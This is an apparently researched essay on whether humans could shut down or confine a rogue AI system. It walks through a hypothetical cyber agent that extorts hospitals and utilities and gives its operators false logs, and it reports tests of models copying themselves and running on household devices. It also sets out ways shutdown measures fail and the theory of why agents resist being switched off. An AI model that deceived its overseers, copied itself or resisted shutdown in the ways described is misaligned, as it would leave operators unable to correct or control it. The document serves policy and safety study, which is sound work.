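|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor the problem | The developer, or the company using the system | The system conceals its activity, or nobody is watching carefully enough |
| 2 | Voluntarily disconnect the network and revoke credentials | The developer or cloud provider | The agent has accounts or credentials that no human knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | The developer | Copies already run on equipment the developer does not control |
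| 4 | Shut down the facility | The data centre's operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5 | Compel a network disconnection | Internet carriers and exchanges, and the data centre's operator | Many private parties control the connections, and the legal powers are unsuitable, untested or both |
| 6 | Disconnect the site from the grid | The utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent uses computers abroad |

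The last step matters only if the earlier ones fail. They could fail because the developer will not or cannot act, because the system has turned its own credentials and monitoring against its operators, or because people cannot agree quickly enough that they have lost control. A capable system could cause all of these failures by deceiving or coercing the people responsible, so it would be a mistake to treat them as independent accidents.

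Adding more safeguards helps less if the same system can defeat them all. Suppose each of the first five steps failed independently in one emergency out of ten. All five would then fail together in only one emergency out of 100,000. But if one emergency in a thousand involved a system able to defeat every step, all five would fail together at least a hundred times as often. These numbers are invented, and the white paper cites signs of AI agents getting past only the first two steps, mostly in tests.

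#### A case in the middle range

Colgan and colleagues imagine a moderately capable system running on hardware that people can identify. They do not base their argument on a threat to civilisation, because officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles in such an emergency.

In the scenario, a mid-sized company licenses a leading model and trains it further for commercial cyber operations. The resulting agent runs on rented equipment in a colocation data centre, a building where many companies house their computers. Over several weeks it breaks into the systems of a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and begins extracting payments disguised as consulting fees. It also gives the company false logs, so monitoring shows nothing unusual.

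The early steps fail as much for commercial reasons as for technical ones. The original developer cannot shut the agent down because the licence gives it no control over the modified version or the machines that run it. Nobody can revoke all the agent's credentials because it has created some that are not in any inventory. The data centre's operator may know nothing about AI, but it now has the most direct physical control. If it cooperates, it can switch off the rented machines and their backup supply without interfering with the grid.

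#### What the law allows

Without cooperation, the government has no quick way to force a shutdown. The white paper concludes that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power fast enough, and that they would realistically have to go through the courts. It calls a grid cut "at best a weak backstop". President Trump may be right that the government has great criminal and regulatory power over AI companies, but that power is of limited use in an emergency if it takes effect only after a court has heard the case.

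The finding is narrower than the paper's title might suggest. It concerns US law and the sites where companies serve leading models, not international coordination or controls built into the models. Willing operators can still turn off their own machines without an order.

The paper identifies five ways an order could fail, including the difficulty of finding the agent's hardware, the backup power that kept data centres running in two recent events, and legal and institutional uncertainties. It argues that current policy proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out the decision.

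New grid rules could help locate the hardware. In a May 2026 alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control*, NERC asks grid planners to find out what each large site does, including whether it trains or serves AI models, and what backup equipment and generators it has. Planners face no penalty for ignoring the alert. Federal regulators have since ordered NERC to submit a first set of enforceable standards by the end of 2026. A draft would require owners to register sites of at least 50 megawatts that connect at high voltage.

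That threshold is more useful for managing the grid than for finding a rogue agent. The white paper notes that the sites able to serve a model are smaller, more numerous and less visible than those able to train it, so many of them could fall below the threshold. A register of large sites would also identify the company that runs a building, but not the tenant whose machines are running the agent.

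#### Systems that can move

The white paper's analysis covers only agents that could not quickly set themselves up elsewhere. It acknowledges that some agents seem able to move rapidly to almost any device. This claim needs qualifying, because a large model cannot run on an ordinary phone. But an agent's harness is much easier to move, and it can call a model that stays where it is.

If an agent can move, people have to stop it before it re-establishes itself on other computers. Let *m* be the time the move takes, *d* the time people need to detect the problem, and *o* the time they need to obtain and carry out an order. Shutting down the whole site can work only if *m* is greater than *d* + *o*. If the order cuts only the grid supply, the computers keep running for a further time *b*, until the backup fails, so *m* must be greater than *d* + *o* + *b*. In the Loudoun County outage, *b* would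 have been at least several days.

The time a data centre can run on backup power matters less if somebody has already cut the agent's network links, because the agent can then no longer reach computers elsewhere. Disconnecting the grid before the network could warn the agent and give it time to act.

### Federal orders to run on backup power

The US government has one emergency power over data centres' electricity, which it used several times in 2026. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the energy secretary issue temporary orders when the grid faces an emergency. In January, as a winter storm threatened blackouts, the secretary allowed the Texas grid operator to direct data centres and other large customers to run their backup generators. The Department of Energy's *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026) describes this as a last resort, for use just before or during the most serious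 level of grid emergency, when utilities may have to cut off some customers to keep the rest of the grid running.

PJM received the same authority in January and May. Another order followed for an early-July heat wave (The Energy Mag, *DOE Lets PJM Tap AI Data Center Backup Power During Heat Wave*, 2026), and another came on 12 October (Department of Energy, *2026 DOE 202(c) Orders*, 2026).

PJM had asked for permission to make data centres rely on their own generators, though the headline of E&E News' *DOE allows PJM to curtail data center power to prevent blackouts* could suggest that they had to stop work. Bisnow's *US lets grids tap data centers for power* explains that under the January orders, data centres could be told to stop drawing from the grid entirely, and could then run their generators without the usual limits on emissions and noise. The purpose was to free electricity for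 other customers while the computing continued.

These orders make it harder to stop a machine by cutting its grid power, because they give operators practice in running without the grid and lift environmental limits that might otherwise restrict how long the generators run. In January the department estimated that the country had more than 35 gigawatts of unused backup generation, according to Click2Houston's *US Department of Energy issues emergency order for backup resources* (2026). That is about nine times the demand that left the grid in July 2026, though much of the capacity may belong to customers other than data centres.

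The orders let a grid operator tell a data centre to start its generators, so the operator must know whom to call and expect the site to comply. In its May alert, NERC asks grid operators to set up communication channels with data centres for emergencies generally. The same channels could be used to tell a data centre to stop computing, provided that someone had the authority to give that instruction.

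Section 202(c) probably does not provide that authority. The Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-23* (2026), the May order for PJM, cites as its grounds a sudden increase in demand, shortages of electricity and generating equipment, "and other causes". A government lawyer might argue that a dangerous AI system is one of those other causes. But an order to keep a generator off because of what a customer's computers are doing would be very different from an order to run one because the grid is short of power.

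### Data centres with their own power stations

Some companies now want their own generators for everyday use as well as for emergencies. The research firm Cleanview identified 46 planned data centres that would supply their own electricity, with a combined capacity of about 56 gigawatts. *White House wins pledge from tech firms* (Buntz, 2026) puts this at roughly 30 per cent of all planned US data-centre capacity. About nine-tenths of these projects date from 2025. Some may never be built, and others may also keep a grid connection, so the eventual share could be much smaller.

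Government policy supports the trend. In March 2026 seven companies, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed a White House pledge to build, bring or buy the power their data centres need, so as to keep the cost off other customers' electricity bills. They also promised to coordinate with grid operators and provide backup generation in emergencies.

A site that never uses the grid has no utility connection for the authorities to cut. Such sites also weaken the proposal to make grid access depend on audits and a working shutdown procedure, because their owners don't need that access. If a site's power station burns gas from a pipeline, as at the campus Meta is building in Ohio, the authorities cannot simply wait for the fuel to run out, as they could with a tank of diesel.

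A data centre with its own power station would still be hard to hide, because a large power station needs permits, turbines and a fuel supply. Regulators could attach conditions to those permits like the ones others have proposed for grid connections. For example, they could require the owner to show that staff can stop the computers and the power station together, and to let inspectors measure the electricity reaching the servers. If regulators set these conditions before the station opened, they would not have to look for the legal authority during an emergency.

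## Whether cutting cables confines a system

A data centre that generates its own electricity still needs network links to communicate with the outside. If people cannot cut its power, they may be able to cut those links. How well this confines an AI system depends on whether the operators know about every link, whether they cut them before anything important gets out, and whether anyone else already has a copy of the system.

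### One machine with known links

Suppose the 200-gigabyte model from the earlier example runs on a single machine, and nobody has another copy of its weights. The operators know all of the machine's links, including any wireless connection and the remote maintenance line, and cut them. However intelligent the machine is, it can no longer send a payment, contact a user or copy its weights to another computer, because it has no link left to send data over.

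Even after a machine's cables are cut, people can still connect it to the outside world if they act on what they read on its screen or leave with a file on a portable drive. Confinement therefore also requires rules about who may enter the room and what they may take away.

A disconnected machine keeps running, with its working memory intact. It can still change or delete files in its own storage, so operators who want evidence should copy it soon.

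Disconnecting a computer stops an agent whose model runs elsewhere. Creative Collaboration's *The rise of Moltbook suggests viral AI prompts may be the next* (2026) gives the example of OpenClaw, a program that turns a language model into an agent. In February 2026 OpenClaw relied mainly on models hosted by Anthropic and OpenAI, so those companies could stop most of its agents by refusing their requests. Refusing requests works less well if the program can switch to another provider, as Nguyen described, or to a model on its own machine.

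### Acting before the data gets out

Few useful machines are as isolated as the one in this example, and operators often connect them to the internet on purpose. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was running a cyber evaluation with open internet access when its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. The institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but that hour does not include whatever the agents did before anyone noticed.

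Cutting a cable cannot bring back data that has already gone through it. Losing the weights would do the most damage, because whoever receives them can start a second copy. An incomplete set is of little use, though, so the operators can still prevent this by cutting the link before the transfer finishes. The table shows how long they would have to do so for the 200-gigabyte model and for a much smaller one with 9 billion weights at two bytes each.

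| Speed of the outgoing link | 200-gigabyte model | 18-gigabyte model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | Under 3 minutes | 14 seconds |
| 1 gigabit per second | 27 minutes | Under 3 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | 4.4 hours | 24 minutes |
| 1 megabit per second | 18.5 days | 40 hours |

At one gigabit per second, copying the larger model to an outside machine would take slightly less than the 30 minutes that OpenAI's staff have to identify a false alarm. Compressing the weights would make any transfer faster.

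Operators can gain time to notice a transfer by limiting outgoing traffic in advance. A machine that answers a few users in text could manage on one megabit per second, and transferring the larger model at that rate would take more than two weeks. A company that serves millions of users needs far more capacity, so it has to rely more on monitoring and restricting access to the files. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends that governments strengthen the security of model weights before an emergency.

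### Copies that nobody can recall

A company that owns every copy of a commercial model can disconnect each site in turn if its records are accurate and its staff act faster than the system can spread.

Other developers publish their weights, and then no single company controls the copies. In 2026, for example, the Chinese company Z.ai released a large model, GLM-5.2, as open weights. Z.ai could stop serving the model and remove the files from its own pages, but it could not delete the copies that other people had downloaded. Ordering the company to shut the model down would not remove those copies either.

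Far more sites can run a published model than could have trained it. One well-equipped server can run the 200-gigabyte model, and universities, cloud companies and many ordinary businesses own such servers.

Published models also follow closely behind the best private ones. The UK institute, citing outside data, put the gap at four to eight months in 2025. Even if a company confined its suspect model perfectly, people elsewhere might have a freely available model of similar ability within a year. Confinement would still be worthwhile, because the two models could have quite different dispositions. Operators who suspect that their model hides what it can do have no particular reason to suspect the same of another developer's model with similar test scores.

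### Whether models can copy themselves

So far, people have made the copies. A system that could copy itself would be harder to confine, because each new machine would add links that the operators did not know about. According to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, success rates on its self-replication tests rose from 5 to 60 per cent between 2023 and 2025. The institute had no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously, and it cautions that its tests do not capture everything that matters in the real world.

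Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, published newer results in May 2026. It told models to break into other computers and start a working copy of a model there. Antena 3's *Autoreplicarea inteligenței artificiale nu mai e SF* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81 per cent of attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 33 per cent. These percentages are not comparable with the UK institute's, because the tasks were different. The researchers had Claude and GPT-5.4 install Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, instead of copying themselves, because their own weights are not public.

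A version of Qwen small enough to run on one high-end processor copied itself in 33 per cent of attempts, and an older but larger version did so in 19 per cent. In one run, the smaller version spread across four computers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, without human help after the first instruction.

The researchers had deliberately given the target machines security weaknesses. In Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, the security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly compares such test environments to "soft jelly" and expects the models to do worse on a company network with even moderate monitoring. Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, thinks the world is quickly approaching the point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI. The test supports Ladish's view that models have the technical skills to copy themselves,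 but it is weak evidence of how often they would succeed against defended machines.

The most recent evidence concerns much cheaper equipment. Zhou and Freeman (2026), who both work at Anthropic, looked at household devices such as smart ovens and Android television boxes. Anthropic published their results on 12 October in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*. They found that a model with 9 billion weights could get itself or a similar model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Models with up to 30 billion weights could complete many of the separate steps needed to replicate, but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole sequence, although The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports that the test left out some security steps.

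Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 on this test by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. The projection may prove wrong, because the trend could slow and a simplified test is easier than the real task. Anthropic sells closed models that compete with open ones, so it has a commercial interest in warnings about open weights. The results may well be sound, but that interest is a reason to want independent tests.

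Zhou and Freeman say that such a replicator would have no central point to shut off, but that it might take days to double. If it doubled every three days, one device would become about a million in two months. By the formula given earlier, people would have to clear more than a fifth of the affected devices every day to make the number fall. That would be hard because most owners do not know that their television box runs an AI model. A replicator that downloaded its weights from a public website for each new device would be easier to slow, because the site's operators could remove the file.

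A system could also spread to computers that strangers offer for hire. *Personality Self-Replicators*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, discusses Moltbunker, a project that claims to let agents run and copy themselves on a network with no central gatekeeper. The post says Moltbunker is probably a cryptocurrency scam, but that a working equivalent could plausibly appear within about a year.

### The comparison with computer worms

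People who doubt that anyone could unplug an escaped AI system often compare it to a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next without human help. Worms have spread this way since 1988, when the Morris worm disrupted much of the early internet. Disconnecting an infected computer stops it from infecting others, but does nothing about the ones it has already infected.

Researchers have since built a laboratory worm that uses an AI model. In a comment under Schneier (2026), *AI Worm*, a reader quotes their description of it as fully decentralised, so that "no single point of control can be taken offline to interrupt its spread". The reader also recalls that a software patch had been available for months before the WannaCry and NotPetya worms struck. Many owners had not installed it, and an AI worm could benefit from the same neglect. A conventional worm that relies on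 one security hole fails wherever owners have patched it, but an AI worm with a capable model might look for another.

The comparison fails because the model is far larger than a worm. A typical worm takes up a few megabytes at most. At 100 megabits per second, a 3-megabyte worm crosses a network in about a quarter of a second, while the 200-gigabyte model takes more than four hours. O'Reilly makes the same objection. He thinks 100-gigabyte transfers would be very conspicuous if an intruder made one for every computer it entered.

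Almost any computer of the right type can run a worm, but the 200-gigabyte model needs several expensive data-centre chips, and the most capable private models may need more. Companies buy these chips in large numbers from few suppliers, and the servers that hold them use a lot of power. Governments that kept inventories of the chips, as they do of fissile material, would know where to look for copies. A stolen model running on rented servers would also depend on a cloud company, which could close the account.

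These objections are strong for the largest models on company networks but weak for small models in people's homes, where hardly anyone monitors the traffic of a smart oven. Household devices are also plentiful. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* cites Kimwolf, a botnet reported in 2025 that contained more than 1.8 million Android devices. But a model that fits on such a device is much less capable than the best ones. Anthropic researchers ran a relatively large model on 15 cheap television boxes working together, but it ran slowly. For now, a system running on unmonitored equipment has to be less capable or slower, though better small models would reduce that loss.

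### Disconnecting the whole internet

Cutting the cables of one building would not confine a system whose copies had spread around the world. Colgan and colleagues list compelled network disconnection as the step before cutting grid power, but they are considering sites that can be identified. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers what the United States could do if it could no longer identify sites to disconnect.

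This RAND paper assumes an extreme case in which the AI has spread or soon will spread around the world, it can survive without human maintenance, and the authorities have established that it poses an imminent and catastrophic threat. Vermeer considers only technical measures that could have worldwide reach and the United States might carry out alone at short notice. He therefore leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to data centres or dividing networks into isolated parts, as well as attempts to deter or persuade the AI, though he says that these are probably critical to an overall strategy.

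A global internet shutdown would be meant to stop the AI from copying itself further and to keep its copies from coordinating. Vermeer considers three ways to attempt it, which the authorities could combine.

One way to shut down the internet is to interrupt routing, the process by which networks tell each other where to send data. The internet consists of roughly 200,000 separately run networks, and a small group of very large ones carries traffic between the others. If all the large networks stopped announcing their routes, most of the internet would become unreachable. But the United States would have to gain control of nearly all of them at once, and most are probably based abroad. Monitoring systems would detect the change and might automatically undo it. The plan would also fail if the AI could find other routes through smaller or private networks.

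Another option is to shut down the domain name system, which translates website names into the numerical addresses that computers use. Twelve organisations run its 13 root servers, the top level of the system. Nine are based in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Vermeer finds this more feasible than interrupting routing, but less likely to hinder an AI. The root servers have nearly 2,000 duplicates around the world, and many other computers keep copies of their records, so most lookups would start to fail only after about a day. Even then, the connections would still work, and a computer program could use the numerical addresses directly because, unlike people, it has no trouble remembering them.

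The third way is physical disconnection. Networks pass traffic to each other in buildings called internet exchange points, and undersea cables carry more than 99 per cent of the traffic between continents. A few busy exchange points handle a large share of international traffic, so disabling those and the main groups of cables would disrupt most of it. But there are more than 1,000 active exchange points and more than 600 existing or planned undersea cables. Large technology companies also have private cables that bypass the exchanges, and satellites provide further routes. Thousands of people would have to disconnect equipment at hundreds of sites. Vermeer considers complete disconnection impossible in any useful time, and expects partial disconnection to slow the AI's traffic but not stop it.

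The forum post on unplugging AI describes this kind of redundancy on a much smaller scale and calls it robustness. Cutting one route does not isolate a machine if data can take another, and nobody controls every route.

A successful internet shutdown would also leave every existing copy of the system in place. People would have to find and remove the copies without the internet to coordinate their work. The shutdown would also interrupt payments, emergency services, traffic control and the control systems of power and water utilities. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes exercises in which RAND put similar choices to a simulated National Security Council.

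Much of the paper's pessimism comes from assuming a very capable opponent. The small models in the 2026 tests, which still make mistakes when they combine simple steps, might fail without domain names or ordinary routes. But a government would be unlikely to shut down the internet to stop slow software on television boxes. Only a much more dangerous system would justify a shutdown, and such a system would also be more likely to find a way around it.

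Vermeer's paper also discusses specialised AI tools that would hunt down the rogue system's copies or compete with them for computing power. He thinks these are more likely to work than the other options, but calls them highly speculative. A tool strong enough to defeat the rogue AI might itself be hard to control.

### A nuclear electromagnetic pulse

The most drastic option in the paper is to attack hardware everywhere at once with the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear weapon exploded in space. The pulse is a burst of energy that creates high voltages in wires on the ground and can damage the electronics connected to them. At its strongest, it would reach about 50,000 volts per metre, enough to produce 500 volts in a wire one centimetre long. A windowless building with metal siding would reduce this roughly tenfold, so data centres may protect their computers fairly well even if they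 weren't designed to withstand a pulse.

A single explosion could affect more than a million square kilometres, but the pulse would be strong over only about 100,000 of them. Vermeer gives an example in which the authorities need a strong pulse over 10 per cent of the Earth's land, or about 15 million square kilometres. This would take about 150 explosions. They could not all happen at once, because the atmosphere needs time to recover after each one.

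Covering a tenth of the land might be enough if the right computers were there, but it would leave nine-tenths of the land without a strong pulse. A system with copies in many countries could survive in the remainder. Vermeer says that the option would be viable only if four conditions held:

1. The pulse would damage or disrupt enough of the electronics that the AI needs. Nobody can establish this without setting off a real pulse, because shielding and equipment vary so much.
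2. The United States would have enough suitable weapons and the means to deliver them.
3. The attack would harm the AI more than it harmed people's ability to survive and keep fighting it. The pulse could wreck power grids, while the AI might recover from shielded machines or backups.
4. Other nuclear powers would not retaliate. Without warning and a credible explanation, they would see what looked like a nuclear first strike.

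Vermeer thinks it may be extremely unlikely that all four hold, especially if the effect has to be global. The third is a particular problem for anyone who hopes to win by destroying hardware, because people need electricity, communications and computers to find the surviving copies, and the explosions would take these away too. If the authorities knew where the AI was running, they could cut the power to that group of data centres or that region and do much less harm.

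Vermeer concludes that existing tools may not work against an AI that has already spread around the world, so preventing that spread matters most. Vermeer also expects countries to have better options if they coordinate in advance, because each could then act quickly within its own territory. Their preparations would have to include ordinary measures such as disconnecting a building, which confine a system only while people still know where all of it is.

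## Whether a machine would let itself be switched off

Disconnecting a building is easier if the machine inside does nothing to prevent it. Some people expect a machine to interfere only if somebody has deliberately programmed it to protect itself. Others think a capable machine with almost any task would have a reason to interfere, whatever its programmers intended. If the second group is right, operators have to plan for resistance even from a machine that nobody designed to resist.

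### The argument from goals

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) traces the second view to Stephen Omohundro, who argued in 2008 that self-preservation is likely to be a subgoal of most goals. If a machine can complete its task only while it is running, staying on helps it complete the task, even if it has no fear of death and does not value running for its own sake. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and a co-author of the paper, puts it this way: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The same applies to curing cancer or calculating the digits of pi. Philosophers call this pattern instrumental convergence, because very different goals make the same means useful.

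Quite simple programs can behave this way. Conitzer's *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* cites an experiment in which game-playing programs received a curiosity reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. They learned to avoid dying because it sent them back to the start of the game, which had become too familiar.

The argument applies only to a machine with a fairly stable goal. A language model that answers one question and then stops has almost nothing left to do. An agent halfway through a week's work has more left to do, but if the operators are going to restart it the next day, a shutdown only delays the work by a day.

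The machine also needs foresight, since it has to take into account that people could switch it off. MuZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind, can plan ahead in chess, but Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, is fairly confident that it does not know people could shut it down. Nor does it have any means of preventing them, because all it can do is make moves in a game. An agent that can run programs or write messages to its operators has more options. (Thornley uses "know" and "want" as shorthand. What matters is whether a machine acts as if it knew that people could stop it.)

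Even then, the argument shows only that staying on would be useful, not that the machine would try to stay on. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. A machine might likewise have learned goals that count against resisting its operators. Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he suggested giving everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

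That is some evidence that current models do not pursue an instruction regardless of the consequences. But it covers only what models write when asked, and operators who suspect a machine of hiding something have particular reason not to rely on its answers.

Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar have tried to show mathematically that a machine is likely to resist being switched off. They assume that training determines how the machine behaves in situations it has met, but leaves every goal consistent with that behaviour equally likely. For each goal that favours shutting down in a new situation, they swap the values of two outcomes to construct another goal that favours carrying on. If there are many ways to carry on, shutting down is the best choice under only a small share of the possible goals.

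In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) rejects the assumption that all these goals are equally likely. He argues that models learn general features of situations, so a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is also unlikely to steal an albino snake. By the same reasoning, a model that has often stopped when people asked it to would probably stop in a somewhat new situation. This seems right for familiar kinds of request, but it is less reassuring about a machine whose training included few shutdowns. Thorstad agrees that more training on shutdowns might help.

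Thorstad mainly disputes the claim that AI threatens human survival, which depends on machines resisting shutdown even when continuing to run would cause a catastrophe. The operators of a suspect machine would worry about much less than that. The argument from goals gives them good reason to prepare for resistance, though they can't reliably use it to predict whether the machine will resist.

### The off-switch game

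Hadfield-Menell and colleagues turned the argument into a small game between a person and a robot. The robot aims to do whatever is best for the person, but it is not certain what that is. It moves first and can carry out its plan at once without consulting the person, switch itself off, or defer. If it defers, it tells the person its plan and waits while the person decides whether to let it continue or switch it off.

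Suppose the robot gives its plan a 0.6 probability of being worth +10 to the person and a 0.4 probability of being worth −10. The expected value of each choice is the average of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities:

- Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Deferring to a perfect judge is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

If the person judges perfectly, the robot does best by deferring, because the person will stop the plan exactly when it would do harm. The robot has no reason to disable the switch, since stopping a bad plan also leaves the robot better off by its own standard.

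Real people make mistakes, so suppose the person makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whether the plan is good or bad. A good plan then goes ahead with probability 1 − *e*, and a bad one with probability *e*. Deferring is now worth 0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 10 × *e*, or 6 − 10*e*. This is more than the 2 from acting at once only if *e* is below 0.4. A person who decides by tossing a coin has an *e* of 0.5, so deferring to that person is worth only 1.

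The 0.4 is also the robot's chance of being wrong if it acts. More generally, if the robot gives its plan a probability *p* of being good, where *p* is at least one half, deferring is worth 10*p* − 10*e* and acting is worth 20*p* − 10. Deferring is better only if *e* is less than 1 − *p*, so the robot defers only to someone who makes fewer mistakes than it expects to make itself.

| Probability that the plan is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | Deferring is better if the person errs less often than |
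|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 40% of the time |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 10% of the time |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% of the time |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | Never better |

In the last row the robot is certain, so the person's decision gives it no new information. Deferring to a perfect judge has the same result as acting, and deferring to anyone else has a worse one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

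The paper reaches a similar result with a more realistic model of human error, in which people make more mistakes when little is at stake. The robot's incentive to defer grows with its uncertainty and with how closely the person's decisions follow the real value of the plan. The incentive shrinks as the plan looks more clearly good or bad, because then an intervention is more likely to be a mistake.

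Designers cannot simply make a robot as uncertain as possible about what people want, because it would then be unable to choose good plans to propose to them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that making a robot more uncertain than the evidence justified reduced its value to the person, and that the loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from.

Later work mostly supports the role of uncertainty. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also finds that a robot has less incentive to defer if it is too certain of what an irrational person wants. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that a robot will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain, when the person's judgement is imperfect. But uncertainty is not always enough, since the robot in the example is quite unsure of its plan and would still act at once if the person erred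 45 per cent of the time.

For operators who suspect a machine is intelligent, the game's main limitation is that it assumes the robot wants what is good for the person. A machine with an unrelated goal would learn nothing from the person's decision about whether its plan serves that goal, so a shutdown would only be an interruption to it. The game also makes the person's decision the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that a robot with other sources might disable its switch, learn what it needs to know and then decide for itself.

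### Why indifference is hard to design

If nobody can be sure that a machine wants what people want, designers might instead try to make it indifferent to being shut down. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) requires something close to this. In its version of the game, the person can also send a shutdown command, and the machine's preferences between tasks must not depend on its preferences about being on or off.

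In *The shutdown problem*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley examines why it is difficult to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise does its work well. He proves three theorems suggesting that these requirements conflict.

Under the first theorem, an agent that prefers its shutdown button to stay unpressed will try to prevent anyone from pressing it, and one that prefers the button to be pressed will try to make that happen. The theorem requires, among other conditions, that the agent thinks at least one step ahead and has no aversion to the act of interfering with the button. A safe agent would therefore need to have no preference about whether the button is pressed.

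The second theorem shows why a useful agent will rarely be so neutral. Imagine an agent whose job is to discover facts, and which can discover between 0 and 5 of them in either a short run or a long one. To be useful, it must prefer more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. Suppose it is indifferent between a short run and a long run that each yield 3 facts. Since it prefers a long run with 4 facts to a long run with 3, it must also prefer the long run with 4 to the short run with 3, which gives it a reason to avoid an early shutdown. Of the 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one, the agent can lack a preference in at most 6.

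The third theorem concerns patience. A useful agent should be willing to give up 50 facts now for 101 facts later. But if a shutdown would prevent it from discovering those later facts, it would also give up 50 facts now to prevent the shutdown. The more patient the agent, the more it would give up to avoid being shut down.

Thornley thinks that training the agent to dislike interfering with the button can be only part of a solution. An agent could keep people from pressing the button in many ways, including persuading them not to, and it might learn to avoid only the ones that came up in training. The dislike might also be too weak to outweigh an unusually good opportunity. Nobody yet understands these systems well enough to rule out either failure.

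Thorstad objects that the first theorem leaves out the effect of being asked. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. A machine could similarly prefer to keep working until a person asks it to stop, and then prefer to stop. The request is also evidence, because people who urgently want a machine to stop may know about a danger that the machine has missed. The off-switch game uses the same reasoning, and both arguments assume that the machine cares about what people want. Thornley is looking for a design that would work even if the machine doesn't care.

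#### Incomplete preferences

The second theorem assumes that an agent can rank any two outcomes or is exactly indifferent between them. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes dropping this assumption. Someone may have no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, and none between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet always prefer mint with chips to plain mint. Such preferences are incomplete, because someone exactly indifferent between pistachio and plain mint would prefer mint with chips to pistachio.

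Thornley wants agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. The fact-finding agent would still prefer 4 facts to 3 in a long run, but would have no preference between any long run and any short one, however many facts each contained. He proves that, under a few further conditions, such an agent acts as if it could not affect when it will be shut down. This should hold even if its other goals are bad. An agent that cared only about making paperclips would try to make as many as possible for each possible length of run, without using resources to make the run longer.

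To train these agents, Thornley and colleagues give them less reward for repeatedly choosing runs of the same length and prevent them from remembering which lengths they chose before, so the agents learn to choose between lengths at random. The method has worked on simple agents that collect coins on a grid, but this is far from showing that it would work on a machine capable enough to worry its operators.

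One objection is that incomplete preferences may not stay incomplete. *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, an online post, describes an agent that prefers a good long run to a poor one, but has no preference between either and an early shutdown. It could arrange to be shut down in some cases where it would have had a poor long run, and prevent shutdown in an equal number of other cases to get a good long run. The overall chance of shutdown would not change, but people would no longer control when it happened.

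Thornley replied in the comments that resistance uses time and other resources. Suppose the agent loses one fact at the first step by blocking the button. It then ends up with one fact fewer than if it had left the button alone, whether the shutdown comes at the second step or the third. He would train agents never to choose an option that is worse for every possible time of shutdown. This seems a good answer as long as resistance always uses some resources, but an agent that could block its button using almost none, or as a side effect of its ordinary work, would be a harder case.

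Thorstad's objection is about usefulness. On one of the grids, an agent can collect a nearby coin in two moves, or press a button that gives it three more moves and lets it collect a second coin. An ordinary agent learns to press the button, but Thornley's kind of agent chooses at random between the short run and the long one, and would still do so if the long run offered a thousand coins. The researchers who trained these agents know about this drawback. Operators who suspect their machine might gladly accept it, since they do not want the machine to extend its own run. A company with a trustworthy machine might not, and the company decides how to train the machine, perhaps long before anyone suspects it.

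### A machine that seeks its own shutdown

Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, discusses an odder idea in his paper for the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. Designers would make being switched off the machine's main goal. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes an earlier mathematical version, in which every moment of running counts as a loss and being off as zero, so the best plan is to reach the off state.

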